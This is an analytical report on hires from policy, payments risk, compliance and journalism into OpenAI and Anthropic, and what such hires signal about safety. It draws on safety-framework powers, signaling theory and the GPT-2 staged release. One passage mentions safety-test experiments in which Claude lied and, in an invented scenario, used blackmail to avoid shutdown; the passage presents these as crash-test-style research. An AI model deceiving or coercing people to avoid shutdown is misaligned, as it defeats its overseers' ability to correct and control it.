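# Moves from policy, risk, compliance and journalism into frontier AI companies, and what they signal about safety

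## What kinds of people have moved into AI companies, and when a hire is evidence

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They recruit mostly researchers and engineers, but since 2016 several have also given senior jobs to people from payments risk, compliance, technology journalism, philanthropy or government. The "revolving door" is the common name for the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates, buys from or tests.

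Companies tend to present these hires as good for safety or governance, while critics often suspect lobbying or image-making. Outsiders can read the announcement of an appointment, but they cannot observe how the company weighs the risks of a release against its launch date. How much they should conclude from the announcement depends a good deal on what the job allows its holder to do.

### What the jobs allow

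Several of the posts grew out of safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules for testing their models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks.

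The Responsible Scaling Officer has strong formal powers. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, and can withhold that approval. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy and decides what the policy means in doubtful cases. The officer helps change the rules they apply, by proposing amendments with the chief executive for the board to approve.

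OpenAI makes the decision at a more senior level. It calls its work on severe risks, and the team that does it, "preparedness". Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews each model's test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them; in OpenAI's wording, the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

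Compliance, the work of making sure a company follows the law and its own rules, has a different place in the structure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the chief compliance officer is one of several executives who may propose updates, and the legal department manages the update process. For details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework, whose decision rules include no role for a compliance officer.

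Policy and global-affairs staff deal with governments. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). OpenAI made three more appointments for work on state policy later that year. According to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*, these appointments serve a strategy of persuading large states to adopt similar AI rules, which may then apply in effect across the country. The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". People in these jobs can affect the law that binds every developer, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives them a formal say over a particular release.

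The last group holds seats on boards and trusts, where powers have changed most. When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The strongest statement of its power came in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general finished reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee has four members, according to Fortune (2025).

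Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public-benefit mission. Under the RSP, the company briefs the Trust regularly and consults it on changes to the policy. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the Trust a better view of the risks but falls short of the SSC's power to stop a model.

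### Four readings of a hire

The simplest explanation for a hire is that the company wants expertise. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies late in 2026 because foreign spies were targeting them. Such a company has an obvious use for people who know how spies work.

A second reading is that companies make these hires to gain influence. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, treats the revolving door as one of the industry's tools for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Dardari writes for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, so this is a critic's argument. But companies do hire openly for influence. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026)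 describes OpenAI hiring lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google.

Hiring a respected person can also make a company look more careful without changing how it works. Olson (2026), in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. When so few people work on safety, one prominent appointment can change a company's public image far more than it changes the company.

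All three concern what the employer wants, but the person hired has motives too. They may join because the company looks dangerous and seems easier to change from the inside, even if the company recruited them for unrelated reasons.

The four readings often fit the same hire. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and took a seat on the SSC. The Foundation stressed his technical judgment and experience of testing frontier models, which is the argument from expertise. It also praised him as an independent voice, which could help a company under scrutiny. He was at the time a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests such models, which could raise concerns about influence.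 He also seems to want to change things, since he had warned, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The Foundation addressed the conflict of interest. In the government job, Christiano would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. This reduces the worry about influence, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted Christiano or why he accepted.

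Press reports can also be imprecise about the role a person has been given. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes Christiano as joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### When a hire is a signal

If motives are this hard to read, it helps to ask more narrowly whether a company that cared little about safety would have made the same hire. Economists approach such questions with signaling theory, which began with the study of job applicants. A signal is an observable act from which outsiders can infer something about a company that they cannot see directly.

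Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. He distinguished indices, which are observable traits the applicant cannot change, such as age, from signals, which the applicant can change by spending money, time or effort. His main example of a signal is education. A signal separates good applicants from poor ones only if the good ones can acquire it with less money, time or effort.

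Spence shows why with a numerical example. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education takes money and effort worth *y* for the first group and *y*/2 for the second. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else, so reaching the bar raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching it takes money and effort worth 1.5 for the less productive workers, so they don't study, and 0.75 for the more productive ones, so they do. The employer therefore guesses correctly who is more productive, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any bar between 1 and 2 sorts the workers in the same way. If education took the same money and effort for both groups, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

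The roles are reversed when an AI company hires, since the employer sends the signal and the public has to interpret it. The public learns little from a high salary, because careful and careless companies can both pay one. It may learn more when the hire has the power to delay releases. A company that would delay a dangerous model anyway loses little by giving someone else that power, while a company set on its launch date could lose a great deal. Hiring someone into such a post can therefore be a costly signal, meaning one that a careless company would find too expensive to copy.

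An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a hire might change an observer's estimate. Suppose 100 companies really put safety first and 100 do not, so an observer who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 50% chance of being safety-minded. If 80 companies in the first group and 60 in the second appoint a well-regarded policy expert, then 80 of the 140 companies with such an expert are safety-minded. Learning that a company has made such an appointment therefore raises the observer's estimate from 50% to about 57%.

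Now suppose whoever holds the post can stop a release. Fewer companies of either kind would fill it, say 40 of the safety-minded and 10 of the others. If a company does fill it, the observer should put the chance that the company is safety-minded at 40 out of 50, or 80%.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after the hire = odds before × (share of safety-minded companies that would make it ÷ share of other companies that would)

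The ratio in brackets is 1.33 for the policy expert and 4 for the post with the power to stop a release. The starting point matters too, and the same invented shares give these results:

| Belief before the hire | After hiring a policy expert | After filling a post that can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 57% | 80% |
| 80% | 84% | 94% |

Two people who disagreed about a company beforehand will usually still disagree after an ordinary appointment, and both may be reasonable. The absence of a routine hire can be stronger evidence than its presence. If a company makes no ordinary appointment, the observer who began 50% confident that it was safety-minded should drop to 33%, because only 20 safety-minded companies would go without one, compared with 40 of the others.

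The 80% figure depends on the power being real and on the company having granted it freely. A company gives up little by granting a right to stop releases if its chief executive can replace whoever uses it. The power is also weaker evidence if the company was compelled to grant it. Delaware's attorney general made the SSC's authority a condition of not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, and a careless company might have accepted the same term to get the deal through. The SSC's authority may protect the public better because a state official backs it, but that backing makes it harder to infer what OpenAI would have chosen.

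Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier AI companies, however, are few and hire publicly year after year, so outsiders can compare each appointment with the results of earlier ones. But outsiders may never learn which releases a hire argued against, whereas Spence's employer eventually finds out how good the worker was and corrects mistaken beliefs.

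### What to ask about each hire

Four questions follow for any particular case:

- What had the person done before?
- What powers does the job carry, and to whom does its holder report?
- How did observers read the move?
- What followed?

A person's earlier work helps show whether the company plausibly hired them for their expertise. The role's powers and reporting lines help show whether a company careless about safety could have made the same hire without giving up much. Commentators' interpretations are weaker evidence because many rely only on the public announcement, though some know the person or the company and add facts of their own.

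The last question matters because posts change after people take them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for each area of risk now reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That same month, the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026). It kept applying the framework in the meantime. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI placed a model at the top risk level for cybersecurity for the first time. Anyone judging a preparedness hire from the original job description would have missed all this. Still, what follows a hire may have causes unrelated to the person hired, and it is hard to tell with only a handful of companies.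 Researchers studying chief risk officers in banking have many more firms to compare.

The hires that people can name are also a selected sample. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) found that deep-learning specialists and researchers with more influential work were more likely to leave academia for industry, because researchers and employers choose each other. To estimate how the move affected a researcher's influence, they therefore matched each person who left with a similar colleague who had stayed at a university. No such match is available for a former minister or a newly appointed head of preparedness.

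The hires that become public are also a selected group. Companies announce the appointments they want noticed, and the lists that outsiders compile are incomplete. The Revolving Door Project, for example, tracks only senior officials from the Biden administration. Some of the people closest to release decisions appear on no list. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* points out that OpenAI did not name the members of its Safety Advisory Group when it updated its framework in April 2025. If careless companies publicize their safety hires more than careful ones do, the hires that reach the news are weaker evidence than the invented percentages above suggest.

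## Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark: from payments risk and journalism to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was still a small research laboratory when it hired Jack Clark, a technology reporter, in 2016 and Daniela Amodei, a risk manager at the payments company Stripe, in 2018. Both rose to policy posts there. Around the end of 2020 they left with five colleagues and founded Anthropic, where Amodei is now president and Clark leads an internal research institute.

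Clark started at OpenAI in communications, and Amodei's first titles there were engineering manager and vice president of people. Since neither joined to work on safety, their hiring reveals little about how OpenAI viewed risk in those years. Their later work and their decision to leave are more informative.

### From a congressional campaign to Stripe

Amodei graduated in 2009 from the University of California, Santa Cruz, where she studied English literature, and then worked in international development and global health, according to Cox's *Dispatch from Anthropic* (2026). In 2012 she was a field director for Matt Cartwright's campaign for Congress. The Org's *Daniela Amodei*, a career profile, credits her with recruiting more than 80 volunteers and making 11,000 calls to voters. In 2013 she handled scheduling and communications in the House of Representatives. In a talk transcribed in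 Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI* (2024), she called Capitol Hill slow and bureaucratic and said she had missed building something with a small group, as she had on the campaign.

She found that again at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses and had about 40 employees when she arrived in 2013. She first recruited engineers. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, reports that she moved into risk in 2015 and also took on user policy and underwriting in 2016. According to The Org, she led three teams with 26 people in all. Steven Levy gave her title as head of risk operations when he introduced her in WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025). She spent roughly three of her five years at Stripe on risk.

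### How a payments company manages risk

When a shopper pays by card and the goods never arrive, the shopper's bank can reverse the payment, and the merchant then owes the money. If the merchant has gone bankrupt or was fraudulent from the start, the payments company usually has to cover the loss. The company can also get into legal trouble if criminals use it to launder money or sell forbidden goods.

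The work starts with screening. Sarah Rende, who runs product risk at Stripe, says in the company's *Your platform is evolving. Is your risk strategy?* that her team's business is understanding who the customers are, what they sell and how they use Stripe. User policy sets the rules on what merchants may sell. Underwriting means deciding whether to accept a merchant, and on what terms.

An invented example shows how underwriters set those terms. A travel agency sells $100,000 of holidays a month, and its customers travel three months after they pay. At any moment, then, customers have paid for about $300,000 of holidays they have not yet taken. If the agency fails, Stripe may have to refund all of it. The basic formula is:

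expected loss = chance of failure × amount exposed × share that cannot be recovered

If 2% of similar agencies fail each year and Stripe can recover nothing from them, the expected loss is $6,000 a year. Stripe might cover that with a higher fee. It might also hold back part of each payment as a reserve, cap the agency's monthly sales or turn the agency away.

After that, staff watch the account. If complaints suddenly rise, an analyst reviews the case and may look for links to accounts Stripe has closed, because banned sellers often come back under new names.

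None of this aims to eliminate all fraud, because a company that refused every doubtful merchant would turn away many honest ones. Stripe's *Calculated risks*, a session for software companies, recommends matching the amount of checking to the actual risk and varying customers' access based on warning signs.

### Which methods carry over to AI

Written rules about use carry over most easily. When a student asked Amodei in 2024 whether Anthropic would work with the US Department of Defense, she said the company based such decisions on the use rather than the customer. An institution could process employee records with Anthropic's model, Claude, but the policy at the time prohibited weapons and other military applications.

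Screening customers carries over less well from payments to AI. A merchant usually sells the same kind of thing each month, so an underwriter can learn a lot before the first payment. A Claude user can ask about staff records in one message and request malicious code in the next. Checking customers' identities still helps, but the company has to rely much more on monitoring what people do with the model.

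In 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful new model from wide release because of the risk of cyberattacks, an effort it called Project Glasswing. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei told students it would be irresponsible to release the model before the necessary patching was complete. A payments company such as Stripe does something similar when it gives a new merchant a low sales limit and raises it later. But the sales limit also caps how much money the company can lose, whereas restricting a model to fewer users makes misuse less likely without capping the damage one user could do.

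Expected loss can't be estimated for AI catastrophes the way it can for payment fraud, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. Suppose that 500 out of 100,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent. The fraud rate is then 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points at 95% confidence. Now suppose that a company has released ten models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of ten clean releases would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only risks above about 26% per release. Ruling out risks above 1% would take about 300 clean releases. Even this assumes that each new model is no more dangerous than the last, which is hard to believe when models keep getting more capable.

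A reserve fund would not help much either. Stripe can refund a traveler, but no AI company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe on the scale that safety frameworks address.

AI companies can stage failures before real ones happen. Levy asked Amodei whether Anthropic should slow down, given experiments in which Claude lied and, in one invented scenario, resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. She compared the experiments to crash tests, which show carmakers where they need airbags and seat belts. That is a good reason to run the tests and publish them. But AI developers have far fewer serious incidents to study than carmakers have crashes, so it is harder for them to check whether a staged failure predicts a real one.

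The incentives differ as well. A payments company pays for many of its own mistakes, which gives it a commercial reason to judge risk accurately. Amodei made a similar case for AI in a 2026 talk at Stanford's business school, saying that Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses and that none of them ask for a model that makes more things up (The Transcript Desk, *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, edited version). This is convincing for faults that hurt the customer, but less so when the harm falls on strangers or the customer is planning an attack. She did accept that there was a growing conflict, since customers want each new model before the company fully understands its risks.

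So a payments-risk manager would have useful habits for dealing with everyday misuse of AI, but much less to offer in estimating catastrophic risk. Amodei herself has drawn other lessons from Stripe. When a student asked in 2024 how the company had prepared her to lead, she talked about growth. Stripe had expanded from 40 to 1,500 people while she was there, and she now writes an annual document telling Anthropic's staff what to expect as the company grows. In 2026 she added that years of working with Stripe's engineers had helped her understand AI researchers. On safety, she credited the teams at older technology companies that had dealt with child safety, misinformation and elections.

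Her jobs at OpenAI fit that account. She knew people there, including her brother Dario, a physicist who became its vice president of research. She began in engineering management and personnel and later moved to the safety and policy post, according to Fortune's *Daniela Amodei*. She also managed researchers working on language models and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. She has said that when two of them disagreed on a technical question, she told them to settle it themselves because she did not think she should be the judge. She counts her lack of specialist knowledge among her weaknesses and says her task is to find the right expert. That can work well for running a company, but in a safety post someone still has to decide what to do when the experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

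### What a reporter brought to OpenAI

Clark wrote about distributed computing, quantum computers and AI research for publications including The Register and Bloomberg Businessweek, according to his own biography. He joined OpenAI in communications and later became its policy director, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

Communications staff explain a company's decisions to the press and the public, usually after others have made them. Policy staff deal with governments and advise on decisions such as what research to publish or which laws to support. A former reporter can do either job well, but any company that wants good coverage might hire one for communications, so Clark's arrival in 2016 was a weak signal about safety. His move into policy was better evidence because it brought him closer to decisions about what to release.

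Reporting is good training for policy work in a field where the important facts are in technical papers. A technology reporter learns to read these papers quickly, ask researchers which results matter, and explain them to people without a scientific background, which is much of what officials need from an AI company. Clark says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people and so reduce what he calls information asymmetries.

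His newsletter, *Import AI*, serves that aim by following AI research from week to week, so regular readers can watch a trend develop instead of first learning about it from a surprising headline. Its readership has grown from 70,000, according to an older biography, to more than 100,000, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*.

It also covers a field in which Clark has a very large stake. Readers can check his account of a paper against the paper itself, but they will find it much harder to notice which papers he left out, or to tell whether his job at Anthropic affects what he finds alarming.

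In 2025, after Clark gave a talk about the dangers of AI, David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear mongering." Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example through rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. When Levy put the accusation to Daniela Amodei, she denied it and said that Anthropic helps start-ups innovate, because so many of them build on Claude.

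That answer addresses only part of the charge, because a company can sell its model to thousands of start-ups and still benefit from rules that burden the few trying to train their own. But a company may also profit from a warning that is true, so Clark's warnings have to be judged on the evidence for them. GPT-2 is an early case where that is possible.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could produce coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model but said the company would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications." OpenAI published a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

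The rest followed over nine months. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. Releasing it in stages gave the company time to weigh the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next. It also shared the model with selected research institutions, which studied its effects.

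This resembles the way an underwriter raises a merchant's limit after a few good months, except that Stripe can close an account, while OpenAI could not take back a published model once people had downloaded it. At each stage, OpenAI could decide only whether to go further.

In August, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, it expected to publish the full model within a few months but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version already out, could change the plan. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had by then found "minimal evidence of misuse." They gave this, the model's beneficial uses and what OpenAI had learned from its partners as reasons for confidence in publishing the larger versions.

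Staged release may have been less deliberate than it later appeared. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted it only in May, when it revised its earlier position on withholding the model. In its August report, OpenAI described staged release as the choice it had made in February.

Many researchers objected at the time. Their most damaging accusation was that OpenAI was seeking publicity, since a model its makers consider too dangerous to publish gets far more attention than one they post online. Defenders replied that the delay had a practical purpose, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) summarizes as allowing time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

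The February announcement alone could not settle the argument, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and so gave up little by holding it back, while gaining a great deal of coverage. OpenAI's conduct over the following months is better evidence. After it had received that coverage, it worked with outside researchers and then reported that it had found hardly any misuse. That finding made its original warning look exaggerated, and a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish it.

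It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, but it could equally mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the people misusing it were hard to detect. OpenAI could not tell these explanations apart because it had no similar model, released all at once, for comparison.

Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, is third among the report's fifteen authors. Amodei is not listed. She has said that researchers trained models such as GPT-2 and that she contributed other skills. In a filmed conversation published by Anthropic, its co-founders remember the GPT-2 launch fondly, and one calls it a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that they did together before founding the company. But the author list does not show who decided to withhold the model, and Amodei's role in that decision is unclear.

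*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release provoked debate in 2019 but that some experts still recommend it. It also describes how the method can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the model later, but someone leaked the model twelve days after the service opened.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that outside auditors may soften their criticism if the company they are auditing can cut off their early access. It therefore suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets to test a model during a staged release. In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI had chosen the testers itself.

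### Leaving to found Anthropic

The seven founders left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic early the next year. Amodei has described them as most of OpenAI's leadership in technical safety and policy. If that is right, outsiders could learn more about the two companies from the departure than from OpenAI's hiring of either her or Clark, because the founders knew how OpenAI made its decisions and chose to work elsewhere.

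In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei says Anthropic's founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with people who shared one view of AI and its safety. They would train large models and do safety research on them, because they believed some dangers only appear as models grow. For example, she said a small model tends to give confused and inconsistent answers, whereas a larger one can stick to a falsehood until someone rephrases the question. Dario Amodei added that they had been pursuing this bet inside a larger organization and came to want a company that made every strategic decision with it in mind. Four years later, Daniela Amodei was still saying that they had been running toward something, not away from anything. Founders have good reasons to explain a departure politely, and this account leaves open what they thought OpenAI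 was getting wrong.

They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission written into its legal form. Amodei said that if Anthropic was not sure a hypothetical "Claude 7" was safe, it could hold the model back with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit than an ordinary corporation would have. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects part of the board.

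These arrangements are a stronger signal than a job title, because a founder who cared only about profit would have been reluctant to give away influence over the board. They are still limited, because the legal form allows Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit in a difficult case but does not force it to. Much more money is also at stake now. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and Cox puts Amodei's fortune at more than $23 billion. If the company now delays a model, it will have to explain why to public shareholders.

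Another objection to founding Anthropic is that a new company at the frontier gives every other company one more rival to race against. Anthropic answers that it can start a "race to the top", in which one developer takes safety seriously and succeeds, and the others have to follow. Amodei told Levy that this was still working, because businesses build on Claude partly for its reliability and will not want to switch to something worse. She may be right about reliability, which customers can observe. But they have much less reason to reward precautions against a disaster that may never happen, and most could not tell whether a company had taken any.

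### What the two do now

Fortune (2025) reports that Daniela Amodei runs Anthropic's daily operations and commercial side, while her brother sets strategy, research and policy. Dario Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that his job is to have a good strategy and hers is to carry it out. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it, reports to her. She is therefore among the most powerful people in the industry, but her main responsibility is growth. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Holden Karnofsky later worked on rewriting, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves risky releases.

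Clark has moved in the other direction. He ran public policy at Anthropic for more than five years, until Sarah Heck took over the team in early 2026, according to The Verge. He is now Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on jobs, security and society. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that the institute began with about 30 people. They came from three existing teams, including the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of the models' abilities.

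Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns as it builds its models. The job is closer to Clark's old work as a journalist than lobbying was, and it gives him access to findings that no outside reporter could get. But he is still an Anthropic executive. The institute will be most useful to outsiders if it publishes results that hurt Anthropic commercially, and they can check over time whether it does.

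Clark still warns publicly about AI's risks. In September 2026 he told the BBC that society might eventually want rules on emergency shutdown switches for AI. He also said that the industry was gambling with enormous risks and had to change course, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had already resigned from Anthropic, arguing that neither company was acting responsibly enough.

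## OpenAI's head of preparedness and chief compliance officer

OpenAI has created two senior posts for managing risk since it hired Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, neither of whom joined to manage the risks of AI. The head of preparedness works on disasters that OpenAI's models might cause, such as a biological attack, and the chief compliance officer handles legal and internal rules. OpenAI gave the compliance post to Scott Schools, a former Justice Department lawyer, in October 2024. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in February 2026.

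### Three heads and a long vacancy

OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, published that December, gave the team the job of testing models, forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. According to Obsolete, the move came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power.

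Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stayed about eight months. In late March 2025 he became, as he put it, an "intern" on a team that applies AI to healthcare, and he announced the change three weeks later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Several teams now shared the preparedness work.

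OpenAI then went about ten months without a head of preparedness. Altman announced the search for a new one on December 27, 2025. In *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, Rogelberg (2025) reported pay of $555,000 a year plus equity and quoted Altman's warning that it would be a "stressful job." According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the new head would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework and put it into practice. The post was in the Safety Systems department, so its holder would not be OpenAI's most senior safety executive.

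Altman named Scandinaro on February 3, 2026. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* describes his career based on his LinkedIn profile. He had spent nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and, before that, almost three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificial training data for the Gemini models. His earlier employers included the software company Palantir and Everyday Robots. His record in AI safety was therefore short, but few people have a long one because the field is so new.

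### What the head of preparedness can decide

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention a head of preparedness and gives the formal powers to other people.

Staff first test the model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They look for signs that it could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds.

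A model at the "High" threshold makes a known danger considerably worse. It might, for example, help someone with only basic training produce a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases either kind of model, and during development too if the model is Critical.

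| Question | Who answers it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Safety Advisory Group, as a recommendation | Chief executive |
| Should OpenAI release the model? | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
| Should the framework change? | Chief executive or a delegate, after the group's recommendation | Board |

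Under these rules, the head of preparedness has no vote on a release and can't stop one. But whoever runs the testing influences all the later decisions, because everyone else relies on the results. Suppose that OpenAI treats a model as possibly dangerous if it solves 10 of 20 hacking tasks, and that a model solves 3 in a quick test but 12 when given better tools and more attempts. A head of preparedness who insists on the second test could change the outcome. OpenAI accepts in the framework that any single round of testing shows only a lower bound on what a model can do.

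That kind of influence depends on the person, the budget and the chief executive's patience, and outsiders cannot see any of these. Filling the post is therefore weaker evidence about safety at OpenAI than giving someone the power to halt a release would be.

### How observers read Scandinaro's appointment

Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said he would sleep better that night. An employer's praise for a new employee tells outsiders very little. Altman's promise to work closely with Scandinaro on changes "across our entire company" is more useful because people can check whether he keeps it. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Scandinaro wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time to prepare.

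The pay attracted the most attention. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, called it "eye-watering" and noted that $555,000 was the top of the range for base pay. But the sum was small for OpenAI. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts the company's annual revenue at $24 billion at the end of 2025, or about $555,000 every 12 minutes. The salary shows that OpenAI wanted strong applicants, but a company that cared little about safety could easily have paid it.

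OpenAI might have had reasons to want someone from Anthropic. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's work on guardrails had helped it win business customers. OpenAI was also facing several wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT's conversations with vulnerable users. Altman's advertisement mentioned mental health, even though it is not one of the three areas the Preparedness Framework tracks.

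MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reported the appointment alongside a shift of resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT. Several researchers had left, some over what the company chose to fund. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

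### The teams OpenAI dissolved

The dates give little support to critics who also connect the long vacancy with the closure of other safety teams. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which was researching how to safely build AI smarter than humans, in May 2024, while Madry was still head of preparedness. It broke up Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team that October, under Candela. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for the highly capable AI it wants to build.) *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported the end of the Mission Alignment team on February 12, 2026, nine days after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment, so this closure overlapped with the final weeks of the vacancy at most.

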